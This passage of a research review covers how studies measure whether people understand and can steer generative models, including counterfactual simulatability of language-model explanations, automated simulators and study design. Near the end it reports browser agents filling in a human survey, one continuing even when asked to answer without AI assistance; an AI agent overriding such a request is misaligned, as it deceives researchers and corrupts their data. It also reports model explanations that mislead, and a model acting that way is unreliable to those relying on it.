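Vafa and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure whether people can get what they want from a model, so it isn't a fault that the benchmark doesn't test whether they understand the model. Engineers have long made the same distinction between controlling a system and understanding it. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) points out that control engineers made jet engines and chemical plants reliable by measuring and correcting a few important quantities, without fully analysing how the whole system behaves. It proposes controlling generative models in the same way.

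Prompt rewriting may still depend more on understanding the model than image steering does, because the user has to anticipate what the model will do with the words. But, as with sliders, researchers can't tell from the final result alone whether participants understood the model. They also need to ask participants to predict what a prompt will produce.

### Newer models and later studies

The image models that Vafa and colleagues tested date from 2022 to 2024, and their results may not hold for current ones. *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (2026) evaluates much newer systems, such as GPT-Image-2.5 and Nano Banana 2, on editing tasks that require reasoning. *MultiBanana* (2025) describes experiments in which GPT-Image-1 and the original Nano Banana worked from reference images as well as text. Repeating the reconstruction task with systems that accept images would require a new rule against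 uploading the target, because doing so would be as easy a shortcut as telling a language model to repeat a headline.

The closest follow-up from 2026, *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues), has no human participants. It estimates which outputs a given set of prompts can produce. The method divides the possible outputs into N groups, such as ten levels of formality, and samples prompts until it is unlikely to have missed any group that comes up with probability p or more. The chance of missing one such group in m samples is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, so the chance of missing any of them is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. With ten groups and p = 0.05, 104 samples keep the second bound below 5%.

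None of three small language models could reliably produce text at every requested level of formality within five turns, when told after each answer whether it was too formal or too informal. Two of them could when the first request included five examples. When image models were asked for between 0 and 20 objects, even the best model typically missed the requested number by about 3.5.

These results suggest splitting the steerability gap again, into outputs that prompts can't reliably reach and outputs that prompts can reach but people don't find. Better knowledge of the model would help only with the second part. *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Rodriguez et al., 2025) gives evidence that the first part exists. In its experiments, lowering the quality of the training data quickly made prompts less effective at producing certain concepts, but changing the model's internal numbers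 could often still produce them.

Other recent studies let people pursue their own goals. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wen, Hegemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that asks users questions, such as what the main element of an app icon should be, offers pictures as answers, and then writes the prompt. In a study of 128 people, participants rated the program's results 19.8% closer to what they had intended than the results of ordinary prompting. This test is closer to real use than copying a target, but it again mixes the two gaps and relies on participants' own ratings. Like image steering, the program also spares users from learning how the model interprets words.

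*DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) uses sliders to revise text. It samples several answers to a prompt and finds the main directions in which the language model's internal numbers vary between them. Another model names each direction, such as warmth, and the user gets a slider for it. Sixteen people found revising drafts this way less demanding than using prompts alone, and felt about equally successful with both methods. Fifteen said they would not have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt.

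The sliders helped these people notice possibilities, but the study didn't test whether they could predict what a slider would do. Mallavarapu and Gu warn that the sliders may be mislabelled or entangled. Researchers could investigate this with interactive reconstruction, using a passage generated at hidden slider settings as the target. However, the text took about 15 seconds to change after someone moved a slider, so participants would not get immediate feedback.

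## Do explanations help people predict a language model, and can another model stand in for the people?

Most people who use a language model have no sliders to move, but they can ask it to explain an answer. Researchers use counterfactual simulation to test whether these explanations help people understand the model. A participant reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then predicts how the model will answer a changed version of the question. The explanation is separate from the response, so a participant can ignore it.

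Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give the example of a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A participant asked to predict whether the model will say that starfish swim would reasonably answer yes. If the model says no, its explanation has misled the participant, even though both of the model's answers are correct.

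*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) applied this test to language models and proposed two measures. Precision is the share of changed questions on which people's predictions match the model's answers, counting only questions where the explanation lets people guess confidently. If people predict yes for starfish, tuna and seals, and the model answers yes only for tuna and seals, precision is two thirds. Generality is 1 minus the average similarity between the counted questions, so it is higher when an explanation applies to more varied cases.

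The explanations in that study often gave people wrong expectations, and precision did not correlate with how plausible the explanations seemed. Training a model to produce explanations that people like may therefore not make the model easier to predict. But precision doesn't measure how much an explanation helped, because most people would guess without reading any explanation that the model says tuna swim.

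### More confidence, but hardly more accuracy

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added a baseline without explanations. They asked 28 student volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes/no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. In the first phase, participants saw a question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. They had to choose yes or no every time, rate their confidence from 1 to 5 and write down their reasons.

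The researchers chose 50 questions and made seven follow-ups to each. Language models wrote three of the follow-ups freely, and the other four changed the original question in a set way.

| Follow-up question | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written freely by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written freely by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written freely by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
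| Adds a condition meant to reverse the answer | 36% | 40% |
| Adds supporting facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key word | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| All follow-ups | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain of two percentage points is about 14 more correct predictions out of 700. If we treat the predictions as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 2.6 points, so the gain could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, far out of proportion to the gain in accuracy, though some of that rise may come from seeing the questions a second time.

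Participants' written reasons suggest that explanations help when they supply a criterion that also applies to the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheap lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict what GPT-4 would say about how many students are guaranteed lunch. When a follow-up changed a condition, the explanation often didn't cover the new situation. For example, one participant couldn't tell whether GPT-4 would still say a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800.

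On other questions, people were usually right already because they assumed GPT-4 would repeat its first answer. A persuasive detail could also lead them to predict wrongly. After reading that mail carriers had less dangerous jobs than some other workers, one participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

### Why the model judges gained more

Hong and Roth also gave the task to two language models. With explanations, accuracy rose by an average of about 31 percentage points for the weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 15 for GPT-4.1. Part of the contrast with people comes from the scoring, because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose.

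For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo judged GPT-4's step-by-step explanations using follow-up questions that GPT-4 had written. With explanations, the share of questions it attempted rose from 57% to 91%, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84% to 88%. If the questions it declined count as wrong, its overall score rose from 48% to 81%. If it had tossed a coin on those questions instead, its expected score would have risen from 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points rather than 33.

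Even 16 points is much more than people gained. On the questions that people also answered, the judge's predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, with or without explanations, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. A language model's improvement is therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation will help a person.

### Knowledge of the model or of the task?

An explanation can improve predictions without revealing anything specific to the model that wrote it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, using 18 language models and 7,000 pairs of cases. In one dataset, the model decided whether a patient had heart disease, and the second case in each pair described a real patient who differed from the first in no more than two features. Five language models made the predictions, and no people took part.

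Mayne and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that explanations delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 75% to 83%, the gain is 8 of a possible 25 percentage points, or 32%. In the experiment, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model, which gave gains of 11% to 36.5%.

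Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from about 35% to 33% for the Gemma 3 models. Across the five model families, about 88% to 95% of the gain remained, so most of it didn't depend on which model wrote the explanation. This may be because the same facts affect the models' answers in similar ways. The researchers emphasise the part of the gain that disappeared, which they take as evidence that models have some knowledge of their own decisions.

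In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared models' own written explanations with feature attributions, which identify the parts of the input that most influenced an answer. Three small language models answered questions about short passages. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages, so this study had no human participants either.

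| Explanation | Gain in exact matches (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Model's step-by-step reasoning | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Model's justification after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word or short span | −1.1 to 0.6 |

The fluent versions helped much less than the plain template with a full sentence, so readability alone did not make attributions useful. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of its value came from information about the passage. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

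One of Hong and Roth's examples shows how this can happen. The follow-up question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the model's reasoning included the observation that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine. The judge correctly predicted that the model would give no answer, but it could have worked that out by reading the passage carefully.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a model's explanations are unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, and that a single run is weak evidence because a model can give different answers and explanations to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that someone who always knew the most likely answer of Qwen3-32B, one of their models, would achieve a gain of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% that its explanations produced. Randomness therefore accounts for only about a third of the gap between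 the explanations' gain and a perfect score.

Some explanations were badly misleading. All five predictors were wrong for between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

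### Explaining summaries and medical advice

In these experiments, a language model works much like a classifier, because its answers are yes, no or a short phrase. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so Limpijankit and colleagues split an explanation into separate points and checked whether each appeared in the model's next output. If an explanation says that a summary should include the key event, a quotation and a date, and the summary of a new article includes two of these, precision is two thirds. They counted only new articles that contained all three.

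In the human part of the study, six students checked GPT-4 Turbo's explanations. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions, depending on how the researchers prompted for the explanation. The medical explanations were also less general, because a small change in symptoms can call for different advice.

Problems with the method partly explain the difference. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the new test cases and split the explanations into points. The students judged that it split 96% of the summary explanations correctly but only 57% of the medical ones. Of its new test cases, 52 of the 90 medical cases contained every point needed for the test, compared with 74 of the 76 news articles.

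The students checked whether the outputs matched the explanations, but they didn't predict the outputs. The study also had no condition without explanations, and readers could expect a summary to mention the key event without being told, because almost any competent summary does. The results show how consistently the model followed its stated approach, and are only indirect evidence that the explanations taught people anything.

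GPT-4 Turbo was a fairly good substitute for the students as a checker. On news summaries, its agreement with the students averaged 0.61 on Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, compared with 0.54 among the students themselves. On medical suggestions, its agreement with the students averaged 0.65, compared with 0.74 among the students. But checking whether a summary contains a date is much easier than predicting what a person would learn from an explanation.

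### When the simulator already knows the task

In automated simulatability, a language model takes the participant's place and predicts the output of the model under study. ConSim, published in 2025, uses this approach to compare explanations based on concepts, which are groups of related words that correspond to patterns inside a model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) repeated the ConSim experiments and found that the simulator could score well without the explanations.

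The models being explained were text classifiers. One predicted a person's occupation from a biography, and others labelled news articles, film reviews or emotions. The researchers selected test texts so that each classifier classified half of them correctly. A simulator that always gave the true label would therefore score 0.5.

Simulators given only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if a simulator matched all of a classifier's correct answers, it would also have to match 40% of the classifier's mistakes to score 0.7. The simulators were given no examples of the classifier's behaviour, so the most likely reason for these shared mistakes is that the same texts are hard for both models.

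On film reviews, by contrast, simulators given only the task and class names found the true label more than 90% of the time, so they correctly predicted the classifier's label for only about half of the reviews.

Adding explanations changed little. Concept explanations usually raised the scores of three of the four simulators by one to three percentage points, while the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, generally did worse with them. The quality of the concepts also hardly mattered. For a classifier choosing between dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Professor" and "Scholarship" as evidence against it. Both methods scored 0.712 on average.

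### When an explanation gives away the label

To block this shortcut, ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as Class_0 and Class_1, so the simulator must infer what each label means from the examples and explanations.

Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They made a deliberately empty explanation that presented each class as its own concept, such as by linking Class_0 to "surgeon". The simulator can then use the class names and its prior knowledge to label the biographies, even though the explanation contains nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons.

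When class names were hidden, this empty explanation scored on average 2.2 percentage points above the best real method and 13.8 above no explanation. When the names were visible, it had no significant benefit. The hidden-name test had therefore rewarded label leakage, in which an explanation reveals the hidden class names. Replacing "surgeon" with another code wouldn't fully prevent this, because related words such as "operating theatre" could also reveal the class.

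### The same symptom with a different cause

Poché and colleagues' simulators could score well without the explanations, as people could in Buçinca and colleagues' food experiments, but perhaps for different reasons. A person who skips an explanation may be saving effort. A language model receives the whole explanation in its prompt but may still rely on what it learned about dentists or film reviews during training. People use prior knowledge too, so the difference is one of degree.

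Two of Poché and colleagues' results are consistent with the simulators relying on prior knowledge of the task. Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where that knowledge is less useful. Telling the simulator to copy the classifier even when the simulator disagreed generally lowered its scores, so it probably had not simply misunderstood the instructions. The researchers do not claim to have proved that simulators ignore explanations. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning, so more capable models might behave differently.

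### Simulated users checked against people

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, proposed SimEvals, which simulate users with a small machine-learning model instead of a language model. The model starts with no knowledge of the subject and trains on examples that pair the information a participant would see with the correct answers. If it can't learn the task from a particular explanation, the explanation probably lacks the necessary information.

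Chen and colleagues compared their simulated users with people on three tasks: predicting a model's output, predicting whether increasing a feature would increase the output, and judging whether a model's training data contained the age fault that Kaur and colleagues had planted in income data. People's results for the first task came from an earlier study, and the researchers recruited 80 crowd workers for each of the other two.

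Among the standard explanation methods in the table, LIME and SHAP score each input's importance, Anchors gives a rule that is enough to produce the prediction, and a GAM is a model that adds up the separate effects of its inputs.

| Task | Information provided | Simulated user | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | LIME | 100% | 82% |
| | Anchors | 94% | 76% |
| | No explanation | 89% | 71% |
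| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 100% | 69% |
| | SHAP | 65% | 41% |
| | GAM | 64% | 46% |
| | No explanation | 60% | 49% |
| Detect faulty data | SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| | GAM | 100% | 64% |
| | LIME | 76% | 48% |
| | Predictions only | 67% | 41% |

The simulated users correctly identified the most useful explanations, but were 11 to 36 percentage points more accurate than people. Small differences between explanations did not appear in people's results. When asked about the effect of a change, the simulated user did slightly better with SHAP than with no explanation, while people did slightly worse. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

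Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, made their simulated users more like people. Their method, XAIsim2real, used decision trees that applied at most two tests in a row, learned from ten examples and rounded numbers to one significant figure. For one task, a second version simulated a person short of time by using only the two most important features.

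The researchers used these simulated users to compare properties of explanations. A faithful explanation closely matches the model's behaviour, a sparse one mentions few features, and a robust one stays similar for similar inputs. The simulations predicted that faithful explanations would be best for detecting whether a model had used a forbidden feature, and robust ones for predicting the effect of a change. They also predicted that faithful and sparse explanations would work equally well for predicting the output, but that sparse ones would be better when people were under time pressure.

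Nofshin and colleagues then gave the tasks to people, using questions about aliens similar to the ones Lage and colleagues used. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks. The simulations had predicted 17 differences between types of explanation. Seven held among all participants, and 13 held among the better-scoring half of each group. None of the 17 was significantly reversed.

This is encouraging for a very simple model of a person, but the study design made agreement between simulated and real users more likely. The researchers chose tasks where the simulations showed clear differences, and included questions that the simulated users had got right only with the best explanation. Groups had a median of ten people, so the top-scoring half was usually about five. Selecting the top scorers also makes each group look more uniform than it was, so those 13 results are less certain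 than the statistical tests suggest.

People given robust explanations were best at predicting the effect of a change, as the simulation had indicated. But several who did well had ignored the explanations and worked out rules from the training examples. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that the explanations were easy to ignore because they hardly changed, which left people free to study the examples. A simulated user can therefore correctly predict which group will score highest even when people in that group don't use the explanations.

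## How can a study show that its score depends on the visualisation?

A participant in a simulation task can answer correctly by guessing, using prior knowledge, learning from feedback, matching pictures by eye, or understanding what the visualisation shows. Researchers can't tell which of these happened from the score alone, so they have to change the visualisation or the questions and check whether the score changes.

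### Taking the visualisation away

The simplest control is a group that gets the same questions and feedback but no visualisation. Its score shows how well people do without one, so researchers don't have to assume, as the standard guessing correction does, that anyone who doesn't know an answer picks at random. If people scored 45% without the visualisation and 75% with it, the visualisation added 30 of a possible 55 percentage points.

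Ross and colleagues had no such group. Such a group would have ruled out guessing and feedback as explanations for people's scores, but not matching by eye, because people need the exemplars to do that.

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can use a simulated user to estimate the score participants would get without a visualisation. After training on only 16 examples, the simulated user built by Chen and colleagues predicted a model's output correctly 82% of the time without explanations and 94% with LIME. A researcher who saw the 82% would know that the questions left little room for any explanation to improve the score, and could write harder ones.

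### Showing the wrong visualisation

A visualisation gives people more to look at, and they may feel better informed whatever it contains. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) criticises comparisons between an explanation and no explanation, arguing that almost any explanation will make people more satisfied unless it is obviously false. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but give no useful information, made people agree with a classifier much more often than no explanation did.

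A stricter control therefore keeps the form of the display and removes the useful content. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged the size of a model's errors. Some also read a written explanation of the case, and others read an explanation of a different case. Accuracy was 45.0% with no written explanation, 47.9% with the real one and 45.8% with the mismatched one, differences small enough to be due to chance. Participants were more confident with real explanations than with none, but their confidence did not clearly differ between real and mismatched ones. The experiment found no evidence that accuracy depended on the content of the explanations, though its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit.

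For the single-dimension task, researchers could mislabel the exemplars by rotating all three labels, so that the low group becomes "medium", the medium group "high" and the high group "low". A person who follows the display would then score zero, while a person who ignores it would still score about a third. Swapping only "low" and "high" would be a poor choice, because someone who followed the display would still get every medium question right and score one third, the same as someone guessing. The researchers would have to withhold feedback, since it would soon reveal the mislabelling.

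### Before, after and from memory

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested people before and after they saw explanations, so each person provided their own baseline. Thirty-two undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics predicted the outputs of two kinds of classifier. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

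The forward-simulation test had four steps:

1. Students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without being able to look back at the examples.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the same new cases again, still without looking back.

Hase and Bansal tested participants on different cases from the ones they had studied, because many explanations reveal the model's answer. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability. They point out that three earlier studies showed participants explanations of the same cases they then had to predict.

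In the counterfactual test, students predicted what the model would do after a change to an input. They did this first without an explanation of the model's original prediction, then with one that stayed on the screen while they answered.

The table shows the average change in accuracy after students saw explanations. The prototype method compares a case with a similar one from the training data. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that would reverse the prediction, and the composite combines the other four methods.

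| Explanation | Forward test, from memory (percentage points) | Counterfactual test, explanation visible (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | −2.1 | +7.4 |

The five methods averaged a gain of about 6 points when students could see the explanation and almost nothing when they had to rely on memory. Removing the visualisation at test stops people from reading answers off it, so this pattern could mean that students used information in the explanations without learning much about the model. But the two tests also asked different questions, and some students said they found it hard to remember what they had studied, since a person who understands a model may still forget the details of 16 examples.

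Most of these changes could be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals extend roughly 8 to 12 points either side. Only the prototype's gain on the counterfactual test was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal instead combined the two tests and separated the two kinds of data, LIME's gain of 11 points on the income data was significant too. That makes two significant results in 20 overlapping comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one. (The 71% and 82% that Chen and colleagues give for people without explanations and with LIME are these combined results for the income data.)

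Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations alone. This claim is slightly too strong for the forward test, because students also studied the examples a second time. A group that restudied the examples without explanations would show how much the extra study helped.

### Questions on which the obvious answer is wrong

Hase and Bansal also made sure that students couldn't do well by giving the true label instead of predicting the model's answer. They chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect model predictions of each kind, so a student who always gave the true label would score 50%. In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiment, someone who did the same would score 75%.

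For a generative model, the obvious answer is often the group of exemplars that looks most like the sample in the question. Suppose a question about the intercept in Sinelines shows a curve with an intercept of 2, a slope of −0.9 and a flat wave, with t from 0 to 6.3 as in the earlier examples. The curve starts at 2, falls to about −3.7 and has an average height of about −0.8. Exemplars with a high intercept have an average height of around 2, and those with a medium intercept around 0, because each group includes both rising and falling curves. Someone who matches overall height will therefore answer "medium", while someone who knows that the intercept is the height at the left-hand edge will answer "high".

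If people do well on ordinary questions and badly on questions like this one, they are probably matching. But the questions must be answerable. Everyone would fail a question about the frequency of a flat wave, even a person who knew the formula.

### Making an explanation gradually worse

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* reports a preregistered experiment that varied how correct an explanation was and measured how well people could predict a simulated AI. Preregistered means that the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis were recorded before data collection.

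The researchers recruited 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific. Each question showed a randomly wandering curve of 200 points, with a peak or valley 30 points wide added somewhere in it. The AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. The random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of about the same size, so people could not easily find the added one by eye.

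A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that had supposedly determined the AI's answer. It showed the feature's location but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so participants couldn't tell the class from the heatmap alone. The researchers randomly assigned participants to heatmaps that overlapped the true location by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone answered 20 training questions with feedback, then 20 test questions without it, and guessing would score 50%.

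| Overlap | People | Average test accuracy | Difference from full overlap, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | −6.6 (−14.8 to 1.7) | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | −14.6 (−22.2 to −7.0) | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | −16.5 (−24.0 to −9.0) | 2 |

The heatmaps looked alike in every group and differed only in how accurately they marked the location, so someone who ignored the heatmap would do equally well in any group. Since the groups' scores differed by more than chance can easily explain, at least some people must have used what the heatmap showed.

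We can also estimate how many people used the heatmap. If we assume that the displaced heatmaps did not push anyone below chance, using the heatmap could raise a person's expected score by at most 50 points, from chance to perfect. At least 33% of people must therefore have used it to produce an average difference of 16.5 points. Across the confidence interval, this minimum ranges from 18% to 48%. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test questions right, while many of the others stayed near chance.

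The experiment had no group without a heatmap, so we can't tell whether the displaced heatmaps were useless or drew people away from the right place. The small difference between 70% and 55% overlap is also hard to interpret, because scores at 70% were already close to chance and had little room to fall.

Not everyone who used the heatmap knew the rule. Of the 23 people who scored at least 80% with correct heatmaps, only 12 described the right pattern afterwards. Some of the other 11 may have known it but couldn't put it into words.

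### Who is left out of the results

Even a well-controlled study can give a misleading comparison if it excludes more people from one group than from another. In the MNIST crowd study, Ross and colleagues dropped anyone who matched no digits. This kept 42% of the workers who used the ten-dimensional autoencoder and 88% of those who used the ten-dimensional semi-supervised model. To keep 15 people in each group, they would have needed about 36 recruits for the autoencoder and 17 for the semi-supervised model.

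This rule selects people by the outcome the study measures. Counting the excluded workers as having solved nothing widens the gap between the two models' completion rates from 36 percentage points to about 48, so the exclusions made the models look more alike than they were.

The single-dimension task had a similar problem. Ross and colleagues excluded people who got the practice questions wrong, which left 91% of those who saw exemplars but only 71% of those who saw traversals. The traversal scores therefore come from a more heavily selected group.

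Researchers can avoid this by checking comprehension before they assign people to groups. The explanation-correctness experiment did so, and its analysis included all 200 people who completed it. If researchers must exclude people after assignment, they can also report the results with everyone included.

### What 15 people per group can detect

Statistical power is the probability that a study will find a difference that really exists. For two groups of n people each, the smallest difference that a study will detect 80% of the time is approximately

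Δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of people's scores. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 from the chosen power of 80%.

In the MNIST crowd study, n was 15 and the standard deviation of completion rates was typically about 0.28. The formula gives 2.80 × 0.28 × 0.365, or 0.29, and an exact calculation for small samples gives 0.30. The study could therefore reliably detect a difference of about two questions out of seven. At the corrected threshold of 0.00011, a difference would have to be about 0.55, or nearly four questions, to be detected reliably.

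The β-TCVAE's completion rate was 24 points higher than the five-dimensional autoencoder's. Even if the true difference were that large, fewer than one in ten studies of this size would detect it at the corrected threshold. The lack of a significant result is therefore very weak evidence about whether the β-TCVAE is easier to understand. To detect a difference of 10 points at the ordinary threshold, researchers would need about 123 people per group.

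Larger studies can also miss real differences when participants' scores vary more than expected. The explanation-correctness experiment was designed to detect a difference of 8.6 points with 50 people per group, assuming a standard deviation of 0.173. The actual standard deviation was 0.237 among people with fully correct heatmaps. The comparison between 100% and 85% overlap could therefore reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, and the observed difference of 6.6 points was inconclusive.

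### Workers who ask an AI

Ross and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT existed. Anyone who repeats the study online now has to consider that some participants may pass the questions to a chatbot.

How often participants use AI depends heavily on the platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, because these people either admitted using AI or copied and pasted in ways that suggested it. The method is imperfect, and some of the Mechanical Turk workers who reported using AI may have been clicking at random, which would also be a problem.

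Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, observed AI use more directly by comparing the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the times of their 712,930 submissions. Although 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, it contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of those submissions. The true rate of AI use may be higher, because three quarters of the workers also used other AI services that the researchers couldn't see.

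Other evidence points to large differences between sources of participants. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a Prolific-funded study that flagged fewer than 1% of responses from 12 companies but about 16% from a thirteenth. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers reported seeing AI-generated answers. The overall rate could still be low, since the 44 would include researchers who saw only one such answer.

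Multiple-choice questions do little to prevent workers from using chatbots. Sehgal and colleagues found that 53% of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-form answers. The single-dimension task is especially easy to answer this way because one screenshot can contain the question, the exemplars and the three options. Counterfactual questions about a language model are just as easy to paste into a chatbot. In reconstruction by prompting, a worker could upload the target picture and ask for a prompt that describes it.

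Reconstruction with sliders is harder to hand over to a chatbot, because the picture changes after every movement and the chatbot would need a new screenshot each time. But a browser agent, an AI that operates web pages by itself, might be able to do the whole task. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin asked three such agents to fill in their survey, ten times each. Perplexity's agent finished all ten times, Claude's five times and Gemini's never. When the survey included a request to answer without AI assistance, Perplexity's agent finished three times and the others never did. The agents were tested on a survey rather than a slider task, and later agents may behave differently.

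Wrong or degraded visualisations won't expose this kind of cheating. A chatbot that reads exemplars from a screenshot will do worse when the labels are wrong, just as an attentive person would. The score then depends on the visualisation even if no person understood it. Supervised sessions are the most reliable remedy, and Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording as a last resort. Blocking copy and paste worked poorly on Mechanical Turk, where 29% of responses were then one-word or irrelevant.

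### A study that changes only the placement

The 2021 comparison changed the placement of the visualisation, but it also changed the question, the feedback and the number of dimensions shown. To isolate placement, researchers could keep the true Sinelines formula and ask only single-dimension questions. Each question would have an example curve beside it, with a slider that sets the dial being asked about to low, medium or high.

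With the separate display, people could answer by pressing one of three buttons, without using the slider. With the integrated display, they would have to answer by setting the slider and pressing "submit". Both groups would see the same curves and learn the correct answer after each question.

The researchers would then vary how well a shortcut works. Each person would answer nine questions about each of four dials: slope, intercept, amplitude and frequency. The researchers would leave out phase because it is ambiguous, and show a clearly visible wave in every question about amplitude or frequency. For half of the participants, the three answers would be equally common. For the other half, "high" would be correct on seven of the nine questions about each dial, so someone who noticed this from the feedback could score 78% by always answering "high", without looking at the example curve.

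Only 12 questions would count towards the score, one for each combination of dial and answer, so a person who always answered "high" would get a third of them right. Everyone would get the same 12, mixed in with the other questions. Two more groups, one for each mix of answers, would see no example curve.

| Result on the 12 scored questions | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The separate display does worse, but only when "high" is usually right | People skip a separate display when a shortcut pays, as Ross and colleagues expected |
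| The separate display does worse by the same amount with both mixes | Integration helps for another reason, such as less looking back and forth |
| The two displays do equally well, and better than no display | People use the display wherever it is, so placement does not explain the 2021 result |
| Both displays do worse when "high" is usually right | People take shortcuts even when they have to operate the display |
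| Neither display does better than no display | The display doesn't help with these questions, so the study can't test placement |

Afterwards, researchers could ask every participant to predict the effect of each dial on new curves with no display on the screen. This would show whether people had learned what the dials do or had only read the answers off the display.

The number of participants needed depends on how many people skip the display. Suppose that people who use it score 80%, people who skip it score 33%, and scores have a standard deviation of 0.25. If skipping happens only with the separate display and the easy shortcut, researchers need to detect a difference between two differences, which takes about

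n = 4 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)²

people in each group. If half of the people in that condition skip the display, Δ is 0.23 and the study needs 36 people per group. It needs 225 if one in five skips, and 900 if one in ten does. With 15 people per group, as in 2021, the study would reliably detect skipping only if more than three quarters of people did it.
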